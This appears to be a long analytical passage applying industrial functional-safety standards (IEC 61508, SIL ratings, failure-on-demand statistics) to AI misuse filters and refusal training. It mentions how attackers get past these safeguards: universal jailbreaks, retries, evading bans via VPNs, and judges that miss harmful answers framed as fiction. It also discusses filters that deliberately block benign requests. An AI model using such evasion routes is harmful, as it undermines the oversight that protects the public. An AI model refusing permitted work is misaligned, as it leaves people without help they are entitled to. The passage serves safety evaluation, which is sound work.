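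The filter runs while the model is still writing, so part of a harmful answer may reach the user before the filter blocks the rest. In one analysis, Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if the filter flagged it at any point, which they acknowledge may understate the attack success rate. A valve that closes too slowly has failed, and a filter's specification needs a similar limit on how much of a dangerous answer may reach the user.

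The safe state also has to be defined carefully. When a filter on Anthropic's Fable 5 model flags a biology request, Anthropic sends the request to Opus 5, which has less biological capability. This is safe only as long as Opus 5 cannot supply the dangerous help either. It is also temporary, because a blocked user can rephrase the question and try again within seconds, whereas a closed gas valve stays closed until somebody reopens it.

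Trained refusal fits this scheme badly because the same model is both the protection and the thing it protects against. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained helpfulness and safety into GPT-5 together. During reinforcement learning, the reward for each answer to a safety-related request was its helpfulness score multiplied by its safety score. An engineer therefore has no separate safety component to test on its own or duplicate.

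Plants face a milder version of the problem when the control system also carries out a safety function. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) notes that rules then apply to keep failures of less critical functions from affecting more critical ones. It is hard to see how a language model could meet such a rule, since a jailbreak that changes how the model interprets a request also changes whether the model refuses it. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) argues that a robot guardrail's effectiveness depends on how independent its safety signal is of the model it monitors. Trained refusal has no such independence, and a probe has only some because its input is the main model's own activity.

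### Four ways to count demands

IEC 61511 does not formally define "demand". Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *How to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs) classified as high-demand mode*, interpret it as a predefined process state or event that requires a response. Predefining the event is difficult for an AI safeguard because the same virology question may come from a vaccine researcher or from somebody planning an attack. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that Anthropic could not tell whether the people it blocked meant harm. A workable definition would therefore ignore intent and count a demand whenever the model would, without the safeguard, give help above a stated level of danger.

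The developer still has to choose how much activity to count as one demand. There are at least four candidates:

- one harmful request
- one conversation
- one complete misuse project, meaning an attempt to get all the answers that a harmful plan needs
- one attacker's campaign, meaning everything that person tries, across accounts and over months

In an invented example, a service receives 1,000,000 harmful requests a year and misses each with an independent probability of 0.0001, so it gives about 100 harmful answers a year. A conversation contains 20 harmful requests, a project takes 10 conversations, and a campaign consists of 10 attempts at a project. If a single harmful answer makes the whole unit a failure, the PFD depends on the unit as follows.

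| Unit of demand | Demands per year | PFD | Matching low-demand band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | SIL 3 |
| Conversation | 50,000 | 0.002 | SIL 2 |
| Project | 5,000 | 0.02 | SIL 1 |
| Campaign | 500 | 0.18 | none |

The filter and its 100 harmful answers are the same in every row. A developer could advertise the figure in the first row while a critic published the one in the last, and both calculations would be correct.

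One harmful answer may not be enough for a project, though. In the tests by Cunningham and colleagues, an attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability only if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. Suppose that each question has a 0.1 chance of getting such an answer (again an invented number). If the eight outcomes are independent, the probability of at least six successes is about 0.00002. If the attacker relies on one universal jailbreak that works on either all eight questions or none, the probability is 0.1, more than 4,000 times higher. The failure probability per request is the same in both cases, so converting it into a probability per project requires knowing how failures cluster.

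Retries matter just as much. A person who may try 100 times, each with an independent 0.01 chance of success, succeeds at least once with probability

1 − (1 − 0.01)^100 = 1 − 0.366 = 0.634, or 63%.

To keep that person's overall chance at 1%, the filter would need a failure probability of about 0.0001 per attempt. The developer could also ban the account after five attempts, which would cut the chance to 4.9%. If the whole campaign counts as one demand, account bans are therefore part of the safety function. However, users can get around bans. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes a user who asked for help with a grant application to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible. After Claude refused, the user turned to VPNs, which hide a user's location, to reach less restricted models.

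The 63% figure assumes that attempts are independent. If one attacker in 100 has a method that works and the other 99 never find one, retries don't raise the probability above 1%. Attackers who learn from each refusal could do better than 63%.

The best unit for counting demands is the one that matches the harm whose tolerable frequency has been set. Each abusive message hurts somebody, so the unit for abusive messages is the single request. For a biological weapon, the unit is the attacker's whole campaign of requests, because one success is enough and earlier refusals do not reduce the harm. Developers can still test individual requests, but they then have to justify how they infer the failure rate per campaign from those results.

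### Which demand mode applies

A filter can score every message without facing constant demand. Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) gives the example of a household smoke alarm, which senses the air all day in a home that may never have a fire. Ten million messages about recipes and homework likewise place no demand on a weapons filter.

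The hypothetical service above receives a harmful request about every 32 seconds, which puts it in high-demand mode, where IEC 61508 limits dangerous failures per hour. The filter's hundred failures a year amount to 0.0114 per hour, more than 1,000 times the upper limit for SIL 1. The filter would therefore not qualify for any SIL, even though its PFD per request fell in the SIL 3 band.

IEC 61511 is less strict about the measure. According to Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, it allows either PFD or failures per hour in high-demand mode but gives no guidance on how to choose. A PFD target tightens as demands become more frequent. In their example of a gas flare system, the required PFD falls from 0.005 at two demands a year to 0.0005 at 20. A limit on failures per hour does not change with the demand rate, which suits a seized valve but not most filter failures.

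A filter that misses one unusual jailbreak still blocks the next ordinary harmful request, so doubling the harmful requests should roughly double the harmful answers. For a public service, the expected number of harmful answers a year is therefore the more informative measure, and it needs recalculating whenever the traffic changes. The exception is a universal jailbreak that spreads online. It works for everyone who has it until the developer fixes the filter, just as a seized valve stays useless until it is repaired, so the time to detect and fix the problem matters as much as the probability of failure on demand (PFD).

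Trained refusal is harder to classify as demand-mode or continuous-mode. Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?* reproduces IEC's explanation that a demand-mode function does not affect the equipment until a demand occurs, while a continuous-mode function controls the equipment all the time. Trained refusal fits the continuous-mode description better because refusal training can affect any answer the model gives.

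Rare catastrophic misuse could belong in low-demand mode. Suppose one capable attacker every five years mounts a campaign to get help with a biological weapon, and the developer will tolerate one success in 1,000 years (both figures are invented). The required PFD is 0.001 / 0.2 = 0.005 per campaign, which is SIL 2. If each campaign consists of 100 independent attempts, the filter's failure probability must be about 0.00005 per attempt, which is in the SIL 4 band.

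It's hard to show that such campaigns are that rare. Leong reports five biological case studies from late 2025 to mid-2026, and if each counted as a demand, the rate would exceed one a year. But some of those researchers may have had legitimate aims, and other attempts may have gone unnoticed. A developer should therefore repeat the calculation for a range of demand rates before claiming low-demand mode.

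### When an answer counts as a failure

A valve's specification sets an allowed leakage rate, and a filter needs a similar limit because answers can be partly helpful. A person who asks about nerve agents might get a refusal, some history, a list of ingredients or a full procedure.

Yuan and colleagues describe OpenAI's threshold as "meaningful facilitation", which means that the answer would materially lower the barrier to harmful action. The policy allows a broad overview of how car thieves work, so answering instead of refusing is not automatically a failure. Training used a safety score between 0 and 1, which let borderline answers keep part of their reward, but graders in the evaluation had to label every answer safe or unsafe. Calculating a PFD requires the same yes-or-no decision.

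Cunningham and colleagues used a relative threshold. They scored each answer against a checklist of details and counted it as harmful if it earned at least half the score of a model without safeguards. This is practical, but the threshold rises as models improve. An answer with 40% of a much stronger model's detail would not count as a failure, even if it contained more detail than the older model's complete answer. A fixed threshold for dangerous detail would be better for a PFD that has to stay comparable over the years.

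The grader can also get the label wrong. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) reports that early jailbreak studies often counted an attack as successful whenever the answer did not open with a stock refusal phrase. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight AI graders label the same 900 answers as refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish. The share labelled as compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. Three small graders caused most of the spread, largely by marking harmful answers as evasive when the attacker had framed them as fiction or history. Without these three, the highest share was about twice the lowest. Human annotators labelled a sample of the answers, which gave an estimated compliance share of 27.1% when weighted to represent the full set.

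AI judges that look for harmful answers can miss most of them. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026), three general AI judges caught between 6% and 65% of the answers that most human labellers considered harmful. The definition of failure therefore has to name the judge and its error rates, because the judge's errors carry over into any test result.

### Why a filter that blocks everything has a perfect PFD

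Harmless requests aren't demands, so whether a filter blocks them doesn't affect its PFD. Like a valve welded shut, a filter that blocks every message therefore has a PFD of zero.

Filters may also trade usefulness for safety on purpose. Anthropic sets its filters to block some requests that it knows are probably benign, and it made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Plant engineers similarly set the trip point well below the pressure that would burst the tank. A block inside the margin follows the specification, so retraining the filter to follow its rules more accurately will not remove it. A count of false refusals should still include these blocks, because the nurse who asks about a lethal dose gets no answer.

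It may be impossible in principle for a safeguard to block every forbidden output without also blocking permissible ones. *No Perfect Guardrail &amp; No Perfect Guard* (2026) considers a language model that can produce any finite string of text. It proves that a guard program can block every forbidden output and allow every permissible one only if some algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy. If no such algorithm exists, a guard that blocks every forbidden output also blocks infinitely many permissible ones. The proof does not establish how often errors occur in practice. For policies that no algorithm can decide, it rules out a PFD of zero with no false refusals. It does not rule out a PFD of 0.005 with few false refusals, and a SIL 2 target might require no more than that.

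### What the rating covers

*Controls and Machine Protection Systems* quotes the IEC's definition of safety integrity, under which a system must perform its functions "under all the stated conditions, within a stated period of time". A rating for "Fable 5" would be too vague to meet this definition, because a rating from June 2026 would not describe the system that had the same name in August. In June, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives as it refined its filters against new threats. In August, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards*, Anthropic rewrote the rules behind the biology filter and retrained it, which cut biology-related fallbacks to another model by about 85% in testing. The safe state, which is the fallback model, also changed from Opus 4.8, named in an Anthropic billing guide, to Opus 5, named in the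 company's post on the August update.

The rated item therefore has to include the versions of the main model, the filter and the fallback model, as well as the thresholds, written rules and any account limits that the calculation relies on. Cunningham and colleagues give a reason to be less strict about the main model. They compared filters that guarded different Claude models and argued that the difference in models mattered little, because the filter's robustness largely determines that of the whole system. The argument is weaker for their final design, because its probe reads the guarded model's internal activity and a new model would need a new probe.

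Khlaaf argues that nobody can assess the risk of a general model without a defined set of operating conditions, because the model has too many possible uses. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design for particular requirements, not a "generic" vehicle, and a self-driving car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe in a city. This is a strong argument against giving a general model's trained refusals a single rating. A filter for weapons questions has a narrower purpose, so its developer could at least state the languages, file types and message lengths that the rating covers.

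Attackers will look for inputs outside those conditions, so the service has to enforce them. When Cunningham and colleagues compared probes with other classifiers on recorded jailbreaks, they cut the exchanges off at 20,000 tokens (word fragments), so a rating based on that comparison would apply only to exchanges up to that length. Ordinary software can count tokens and end any conversation that reaches the limit, but this would also cut off some harmless ones.

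## How many tests would support a given figure?

Engineers calculate a valve's PFD from its failure rate and its test interval, but a trained network has no failure rate to look up. Developers can instead estimate the filter's PFD by sending it many demands and counting how many it misses. Nuclear engineers have used this method since the 1990s to test the software that shuts down reactors. The arithmetic is short, and an AI developer can probably run the required tests more cheaply than a reactor operator can, but it is much harder to meet the conditions under which the arithmetic is valid.

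### Counting tests without a failure

Suppose that a filter misses each demand with probability p. If the tests are independent, the chance that it passes n of them in a row is (1 − p)^n. A filter with a PFD of 0.01 has a 37% chance of passing 100 tests, so 100 clean results are weak evidence that the PFD is any lower. Its chance of passing 299 tests is just under 5%. A tester who sees 299 clean results can therefore claim a PFD below 0.01 with 95% confidence, because a filter no better than 0.01 would rarely produce such a run. Solving for n gives the general formula:

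n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − PFD), rounded up

If no test fails, the number of tests needed is roughly 3 divided by the PFD at 95% confidence, and 4.6 divided by the PFD at 99%. The last column of the table gives the number needed to support the same claim if exactly one test fails.

| PFD below | Enough for | 95% confidence, no failures | 99% confidence, no failures | 95% confidence, one failure |
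|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | SIL 1 | 29 | 44 | 46 |
| 0.01 | SIL 2 | 299 | 459 | 473 |
| 0.001 | SIL 3 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 4,742 |
| 0.0001 | SIL 4 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 47,437 |
| 0.00001 | beyond SIL 4 | 299,572 | 460,515 | 474,385 |

A run of tests without failures supports only the numerical part of a SIL claim. In *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, a contributor to a system safety mailing list rejects the idea that longer testing earns a component a higher SIL. The test figure also differs from the valve's PFDavg, which is the fraction of time the valve is unavailable. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* explains that in the model behind the test figure, the probability of failure stays the same from one demand to the next.

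The same formula applies to targets inside a band, so the tank's target of 0.005 would take 598 clean tests. The rare weapons campaigns in the previous section had the same target, so a tester would need to stage 598 campaigns of 100 attempts each, or 59,800 attempts. Testing single attempts instead would not reduce the number of attempts, since the matching target of 0.00005 per attempt takes 59,914 tests.

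A filter also has to be much better than its target to have a good chance of passing. If the target is 0.001, a filter with a true PFD of 0.0005 would pass all 2,995 tests only 22% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a PFD of about 0.000035, which is 28 times lower than the target.

*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) points out that IEC 61508 attaches no confidence level to the probabilities in its SIL tables. Two assessors could therefore accept the same PFD of 0.001, one after 2,995 tests and the other after 4,603.

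A system can meet a PFD bound with 99% confidence and still be likely to fail over many future demands. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, warn against treating the bound as the true value, and they ask how likely the system is to handle its future demands without failure. Their uniform prior treats every PFD between 0 and 1 as equally likely before testing. After 4,602 clean tests, the chance of no failure is 99% over the next 46 demands but only 82% over the next 1,000. The hypothetical chat service in the previous section received 1,000,000 harmful requests a year. By the same formula, a filter with that test record would have about a 0.5% chance of a year without a miss, and the expected number of misses that year would be about 217.

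### Retesting after a failure

Littlewood and Wright studied a case in which a utility had offered to show, using 5,000 simulated demands, that its reactor's shutdown software had a PFD of 0.001. For 99% confidence, 4,603 demands without a failure would have been enough. If one demand failed and testing continued on the same software, the total needed would rise to 6,636. But no regulator would accept a reactor protection system with a known fault, so the developers would have to fix it first, and somebody would have to decide how many tests the repaired version must pass.

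One proposal was to treat the repaired version as new and repeat the original test. This is less strict than it sounds, because it ignores the failure as well as the successful demands before it. A system that takes the same test often enough will eventually pass, whatever its PFD.

Suppose a filter has a PFD of exactly 0.001, and its developer patches every jailbreak found in testing without improving the overall rate. Each new run of 2,995 tests has a 5% chance of finding no failures. Over 14 rounds of patching and retesting, the chance of at least one such run is 1 − 0.95^14, or 51%. A developer who published only that run would be claiming 95% confidence that the PFD is below 0.001, when it is still exactly 0.001.

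Littlewood and Wright's alternative is to keep counting every demand and every failure from the beginning. They give two versions of the rule, both of which start at 4,602 clean demands. (The uniform prior needs one test fewer than the formula above.)

| Failures so far | Total demands for 99% confidence in a PFD below 0.001 | Total demands for a 99% chance that the next 46 succeed |
|---|---|---|
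| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,229 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 13,855 |
| 3 | 10,041 | 18,481 |

Under the rule based on a PFD bound, after a failure on demand 1,000 the repaired version must pass 5,635 more demands. After a failure on demand 4,602, it must pass only 2,033 more, which is a shorter test than the one just failed. Littlewood and Wright prefer the rule based on future demands, under which a failure always makes the next test longer. Even a failure on the last demand would require another 4,627.

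Both rules assume that a repair doesn't raise the PFD, but Littlewood and Wright concede that a bad fix could raise it by any amount. A programmer who corrects a trip point changes one line, and colleagues can check what else depends on it. The risk matters much more for a filter, because retraining can change its response to any prompt. A developer who retrains after a failure would need at least the longer test, and probably a new one that gives no credit for the old version's successes.

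### Annex D and its conditions

Annex D of IEC 61508 Part 7 has a table of test counts for existing software with an operating history. *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* (Ladkin 2015) reproduces the main figures, which are rounded versions of the counts above. Supporting a PFD below 0.001 takes 3,000 failure-free demands at 95% confidence, or 4,600 at 99%. For functions in continuous use, the table gives hours instead of demands. At 95% confidence, SIL 1 takes 300,000 hours (34 years) without a failure and SIL 4 takes 300 million hours (about 34,000 years), though running many copies at once shortens the wait.

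According to Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, assessors report that many developers want to put their operating hours into this table and read off a SIL. This generally doesn't work, because the conditions behind the table do not hold. Ladkin and Littlewood consider the annex sparse and sometimes misleading about those conditions. Four of them matter most for a filter:

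- the tests come from the operational profile, the mix of demands that the system will meet in use
- the tests are independent of one another
- the judge of each result is always right
- the tested item is the one in service, and it does not change.

Experts have argued for years about what to do with the annex. Ladkin's (2016) slides, *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, which share the paper's title, listed two options. The committee could make minimal corrections, or narrow the annex and move the detail into a separate document. An October 2022 mailing-list post, *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, described near-universal agreement that the annex was not enough and much disagreement about what more to say. The third edition keeps the annex. IEC describes the change as a revision with new wording, explanations and examples, and still lists the new Part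 7 as in development. The new explanations may prevent some misuse, but they cannot make the annex's conditions easier to meet.

### Do the prompts match real demands?

For the reactor, the testers had a simulator that both sides accepted as representative. According to Littlewood and Wright, the utility defined the operational profile by first listing basic scenarios, such as a pipe break with loss of coolant, and giving each a probability. It then gave probabilities to details within each scenario, such as the size and location of the break. Using this profile, a program could draw as many random demands as the test needed.

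A filter's testers could copy this method by drawing a type of harmful request first and then its language, length and wording. The probabilities used for these draws would be less reliable than an engineer's estimate of how often a given kind of pipe breaks, because the mix of harmful requests depends on what people want and have recently learned, and can change within a week. Attackers who pick only the inputs most likely to succeed would be even harder to account for.

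The mix of demands in the tests has to be very close to the mix in use. Suppose 0.1% of the demands in use are in a cipher that the tests don't include, and the filter misses all of them. Those misses alone add 0.001 to the PFD, which is the entire allowance for SIL 3. Running more tests would not reveal the problem unless some of them used the cipher.

Ladkin and Littlewood require the inputs in use to have the same distribution as the inputs tested, and they give an example from conventional software. Some programs have a maintenance mode, switched on by a particular combination of inputs, in which the safety function doesn't work. That combination isn't part of normal use, so it doesn't appear in the operating history. If a new application occasionally produces it, the software fails there despite a perfect record.

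They go further when discussing a real-time operating system, saying that exactly the inputs already seen must occur again. This is stricter than the mathematics requires. A random sample can support a claim about inputs outside the sample, as long as future inputs come from the same distribution. If exact repeats were necessary, nobody could test a filter, because long conversations almost never repeat word for word.

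AI test sets are rarely random samples. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, argue this for image recognition. Dataset builders choose categories and then fill each one with whatever pictures they can find. Survey statisticians call this quota sampling, and it gives less reliable estimates than random sampling. Goldman and Tsotsos also cite classifiers that did much worse on new test images collected in the same way as the originals. Jailbreak test sets often have the same structure, with a quota of prompts for each kind of harm.

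Goldman and Tsotsos allow one exception, for a process that supplies every relevant case. A hospital could keep every X-ray it takes in a year and treat the collection as a random sample for that hospital, provided that its X-rays do not change much from year to year. A chat service's logs are similar, but the service first has to find the demands in them. If it looks only at exchanges that the filter flagged, the sample will contain only demands that the filter caught, and the estimated PFD will always be zero.

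Drawing messages at random avoids that bias but requires a lot of labelling. With the invented traffic from earlier sections, ten million harmless messages a day and a million harmful requests a year, about one message in 3,650 is a demand. Finding 2,995 demands would therefore mean labelling about 11 million messages. Searching with a different classifier would reduce the labelling, but the sample would leave out demands that classifier misses.

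Unrepresentative tests, such as hand-picked prompts, can still reveal real weaknesses in a filter that the developer can fix, but passing them all doesn't support any particular PFD.

### When 10,000 prompts are worth 198 tests

Littlewood and Wright call the independence of reactor demands an idealisation, but a reasonable one, because real demands occur far apart in time and the system restarts between them. Testers of filters usually produce prompts in bulk by writing a template, such as a story in which a character needs a recipe, and inserting different harmful requests into it. If the filter misses one prompt from a template, it will probably miss others from the same template.

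Suppose that a team makes 100 prompts from each of 100 templates and the filter blocks all 10,000. The formula for independent tests gives a 95% bound on the PFD of 0.0003, or 0.03%, which is in the SIL 3 band. But suppose that results within a template have a correlation of 0.5, where 0 would mean that one result tells us nothing about the others and 1 would mean that all prompts from a template succeed or fail together. (The numbers are invented.) Survey statisticians correct for such clusters by dividing the sample size by the design effect:

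- design effect = 1 + (prompts per template − 1) × correlation = 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5
- effective number of tests = 10,000 / 50.5 = 198
- 95% bound on the PFD = 1 − 0.05^(1/198) = 0.015, or 1.5%.

The bound is about 50 times higher, so the claim falls from SIL 3 to SIL 1. The correction is approximate because the design effect describes the spread of an average, not the chance of a test run with no failures. It still gives the right scale, but the result depends heavily on the correlation.

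| Correlation within a template | Effective tests out of 10,000 | 95% bound on the PFD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 0.01 | 5,025 | 0.06% |
| 0.1 | 917 | 0.33% |
| 0.5 | 198 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 100 | 3.0% |

Even a correlation of 0.01 halves the value of the test. The team can't estimate the correlation from a run with no failures, because every result is the same. They would have to estimate it from another test that had some failures, such as one on an older filter, and assume that the new filter behaves similarly.

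Adding prompts to existing templates barely increases the effective number of tests. With 1,000 prompts per template instead of 100, the team would run 100,000 tests and raise the effective number from 198 to 200. To reach 2,995 effective tests at a correlation of 0.5, it would need about 1,513 templates of 100 prompts each. Writing new templates takes more thought than filling them in, so it is the main effort in a large test.

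The problem comes from choosing templates, not from similarity between prompts. If testers drew each prompt separately at random from real demands, a popular template would appear about as often as people use it, and the tests would be independent even if many prompts were alike.

Randomness in a language model's answers is a smaller problem. Ladkin and Littlewood assume a deterministic program that starts each run from a defined state, whereas a chatbot may answer the same prompt differently each time. Ladkin thinks the requirement can probably be relaxed. For a filter, starting every test in a new conversation and counting one answer per prompt should be enough. Sending the same prompt 100 times shows how much the answers vary but adds very little to the number of independent tests.

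### What happens when the judge makes mistakes

It is fairly clear whether a simulated reactor shut down safely, and both sides in Littlewood and Wright's case accepted that testers could judge this correctly every time. But testing a filter requires a person or another model to judge whether each answer gave dangerous help.

If the judge catches a share s of the real failures, the tests measure s × PFD, so the true bound is the apparent bound divided by s. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, s ranged from 0.06 to 0.65 for the three general AI judges. With the best of these judges, 2,995 apparently clean tests support a PFD of 0.0015 instead of 0.001, and with the worst they support only 0.017, which is SIL 1.

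More tests can make up for mistakes of this kind if the mistakes are random. Supporting a claim of 0.001 would take about 4,600 tests with the best judge and about 50,000 with the worst. But if the judge consistently passes harmful answers that an attacker has framed as fiction, a filter could miss every demand of that type and still have no recorded failures after a million tests.

False alarms, by contrast, inflate the failure count. A judge that wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000 will raise about three false alarms in 2,995 tests, so even a perfect filter would have only a 5% chance of finishing with no flagged answers. The usual remedy is to have people check every flagged answer. This removes false alarms but doesn't catch missed failures, because nobody rereads the answers that the judge passed. To estimate s, testers also need people to label a random sample of passed answers.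 At a failure rate near 0.001, that sample would need thousands of answers to contain even a few real failures, so in practice testers will have to measure the judge on a separate set with more harmful answers.

### A filter that keeps changing

A retrained filter starts with no operating history. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a textbook chapter on evaluating software by running it, explains why the same is true of ordinary software after even a small update. Conventional programs branch sharply at many points, so a slight change in the code or its inputs can produce very different behaviour. According to the chapter, the annex's conditions are so strict that its guidance is "all but inapplicable in most cases for software".

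Losing the history is less of a burden for a filter than for a reactor, because a program can send thousands of prompts an hour and the developer can test every release. But the prompts have to be new each time. If the developer has trained the filter on last month's test prompts, or used scores on them to choose between versions, passing those prompts again is weak evidence that the filter will handle other demands.

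Some researchers are looking for ways to use evidence about one system to support claims about another. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) studies claims such as "proven in use" and "globally at least equivalent", and combines statistical evidence with a claim that the new situation is an improvement. A developer might use such a method to give a retrained filter some credit for its predecessor's record. The developer would first need good grounds for believing that the new version is no worse overall, and retraining alone doesn't provide them.

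### Starting from a belief that the filter is perfect

The counts so far don't account for what engineers knew before the tests. With Bayesian statistics, they can state a prior belief as a probability and update it with the results. But nobody can honestly write down a complete probability distribution for an unknown PFD. In conservative Bayesian inference, an expert gives only one or two points on that distribution, and the analyst assumes the worst about the rest.

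Bishop and colleagues show that such a belief supports only a weak claim without tests. An expert who believes the PFD is below y, with probability x of being wrong, can safely use only a PFD of x + y − xy, because in the worst case the system always fails if the belief is wrong. For example, an expert who believes the PFD is below 0.0001 would need 99.91% confidence in that belief to use a figure of 0.001.

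A small number of failure-free tests can greatly reduce the usable figure. An expert who is 99% confident that the PFD is below 0.0005 can use a figure of 0.0105 before any tests and 0.00057 after only 50 tests without a failure. However, the usable figure never drops below 0.0005, no matter how many tests the system passes, because the expert's stated belief doesn't rule out a true value of exactly 0.0005.

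Belief in perfection removes this floor. Suppose that an expert gives a 90% probability to a system having no faults at all and declines to say anything about the other 10%. The system then passes 1,000 tests. The worst case puts the whole 10% on a single PFD. A large value would almost certainly have shown up in the tests and a tiny one would do little harm, so the most damaging value is close to 1 in 1,000. A system with a PFD of 0.001 has a 0.368 chance of passing 1,000 tests. Therefore:

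- weight of the faulty case after the tests = 0.1 × 0.368 = 0.0368
- probability that the system is faulty = 0.0368 / (0.9 + 0.0368) = 0.039
- expected PFD = 0.039 × 0.001 = 0.000039.

This agrees with the figure that Bishop and colleagues calculate and falls within the SIL 4 band. With a uniform prior, the same 1,000 tests give an expected PFD of about 0.001, which is about 25 times higher. Most of the claim therefore comes from the prior belief, as repeating the calculation with weaker beliefs shows.

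| Prior belief that there is no fault | Worst-case expected PFD after 1,000 clean tests |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.00004 |
| 50% | 0.0003 |
| 10% | 0.0011 |
| 1% | 0.0026 |

Bishop and colleagues say an expert might reasonably believe a system is perfect when its function and design are both very simple and parts of it have been verified mathematically. In *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues likewise restrict the idea to software simple enough to be "possibly perfect", where perfect means that it will never fail in a specific operating environment.

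A 90% belief of this sort seems hard to justify for a jailbreak filter. The filter has to judge free text in any language, its design is a large table of learned numbers, and nobody has a formal specification of dangerous help to verify it against. Developers also keep finding jailbreaks and retraining the filter. Even 1% looks generous for a classifier that serves the public, and at 1% the method gives a worse figure than the uniform prior does.

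A defender could narrow the operating environment to inputs on which the filter might plausibly never fail, such as short, plainly worded requests in English. But the service would then have to keep everything else out, and recognising plain wording would require another classifier. The method suits the ordinary code around the filter better. A function that ends any conversation at 20,000 tokens is short enough to verify, and an engineer could reasonably be 90% sure that it has no fault.

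### How far testing has gone in practice

The formula also shows when testing becomes impractical. Some flight-critical aircraft systems have a target of 0.000000001 failures per hour. Showing this at 95% confidence takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years. Even a thousand copies running in parallel would need 342 years. Butler and Finelli (1993) and Littlewood and Strigini (1993) both describe this limit. Ladkin and Littlewood draw on both papers when they conclude that statistical evaluation alone is rarely enough to establish confidence in critical software. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, which also relies on Littlewood and Strigini, puts the limit of statistical testing at a failure probability of around 0.0001 and suggests that 0.001 is easier to achieve in many cases. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood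 calls the reliability levels that can be justified scientifically "relatively modest".

The best-known attempt involved Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station that regulators licensed in the 1990s. Its reactor has two protection systems that can shut it down, a primary one based on software and a simpler secondary one based on hardware. In a 1991 parliamentary answer (Hansard, *Sizewell B*), a minister said inspectors would not consent to using the software until the operator had made an acceptable safety case.

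According to Bishop and colleagues, the primary system was originally required to have a PFD no worse than 0.0001. Nuclear experts could not agree that the evidence, which included the quality of the development process, testing and code analysis, supported that figure with enough confidence. The operator then reviewed the safety case for the whole plant and found that 0.001 would be sufficient, partly because it could claim greater reliability for the secondary system. Regulators accepted the revised figure on qualitative evidence.

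Engineers had planned to test the primary system well before this. *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system [at Sizewell B]* (Tooley and Stokes, 1992) describes a programme for the second half of 1992, using a representative set of the equipment and a purpose-built test rig. The large statistical test came after the reactor had its licence. According to Bishop and colleagues, it supported a PFD of 0.001 with high confidence. The unnamed reactor that Littlewood and Wright describe matches this one in its claim of 0.001, its simple backup system and its test outside the licensing process. If it is the same reactor, the plan was for about 5,000 test demands. Supporting the original claim of 0.0001 would have taken ten times as many.

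An AI developer could run 5,000 prompts in an afternoon and 50,000 soon after. The Sizewell test was stronger evidence than either would be, because its engineers had an agreed simulator, a clear definition of success and software that stayed the same. Even so, the test was never the main argument for the system's safety.

British nuclear operators still use statistical testing in a supporting role. Kuball (2024), in slides for the energy company EDF, describes a case with two independent legs: an assessment of how the manufacturer developed the system, and a set of extra checks by the operator or its agent, which may include randomly generated tests. A research report published by ONR, the UK's nuclear regulator, reviewed practice in several industries and concluded that no single method is sufficient to estimate software reliability accurately.

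## Can failures too rare to observe be estimated?

A tester who sends a filter 2,995 prompts and sees no failures has 2,995 identical results. Language models can provide more information because they usually sample each token from a list of probabilities. A prompt that was refused once may have a one in 100 chance of getting a harmful answer the next time, or one in ten million, and a tester can often find out which. Watching a valve close gives a technician no comparable probabilities.

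Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of that exact answer, even if it is too rare to observe. An answer of ten tokens with a probability of 0.1 each has a probability of one in ten billion, which can be calculated in a single pass through the model. But the same dangerous advice can be worded in many ways, and this calculation covers only one. Sending the same prompt thousands of times and counting the harmful answers covers every wording, but rarely detects probabilities much smaller than one divided by the number of repeats.

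In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sent 313 harmful requests to five open models, without any jailbreak, and used an AI judge to score the answers.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
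| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the failures in the last column may be false alarms. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer as harmful for 63% of requests, even if every answer were safe. The judge used here can't have been that unreliable on Olmo's refusals, though.

### Forecasting the worst prompt

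Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used these probabilities to forecast failures that a test was too small to contain. They call the chance that a prompt produces a given harmful output its elicitation probability, p. The method relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records:

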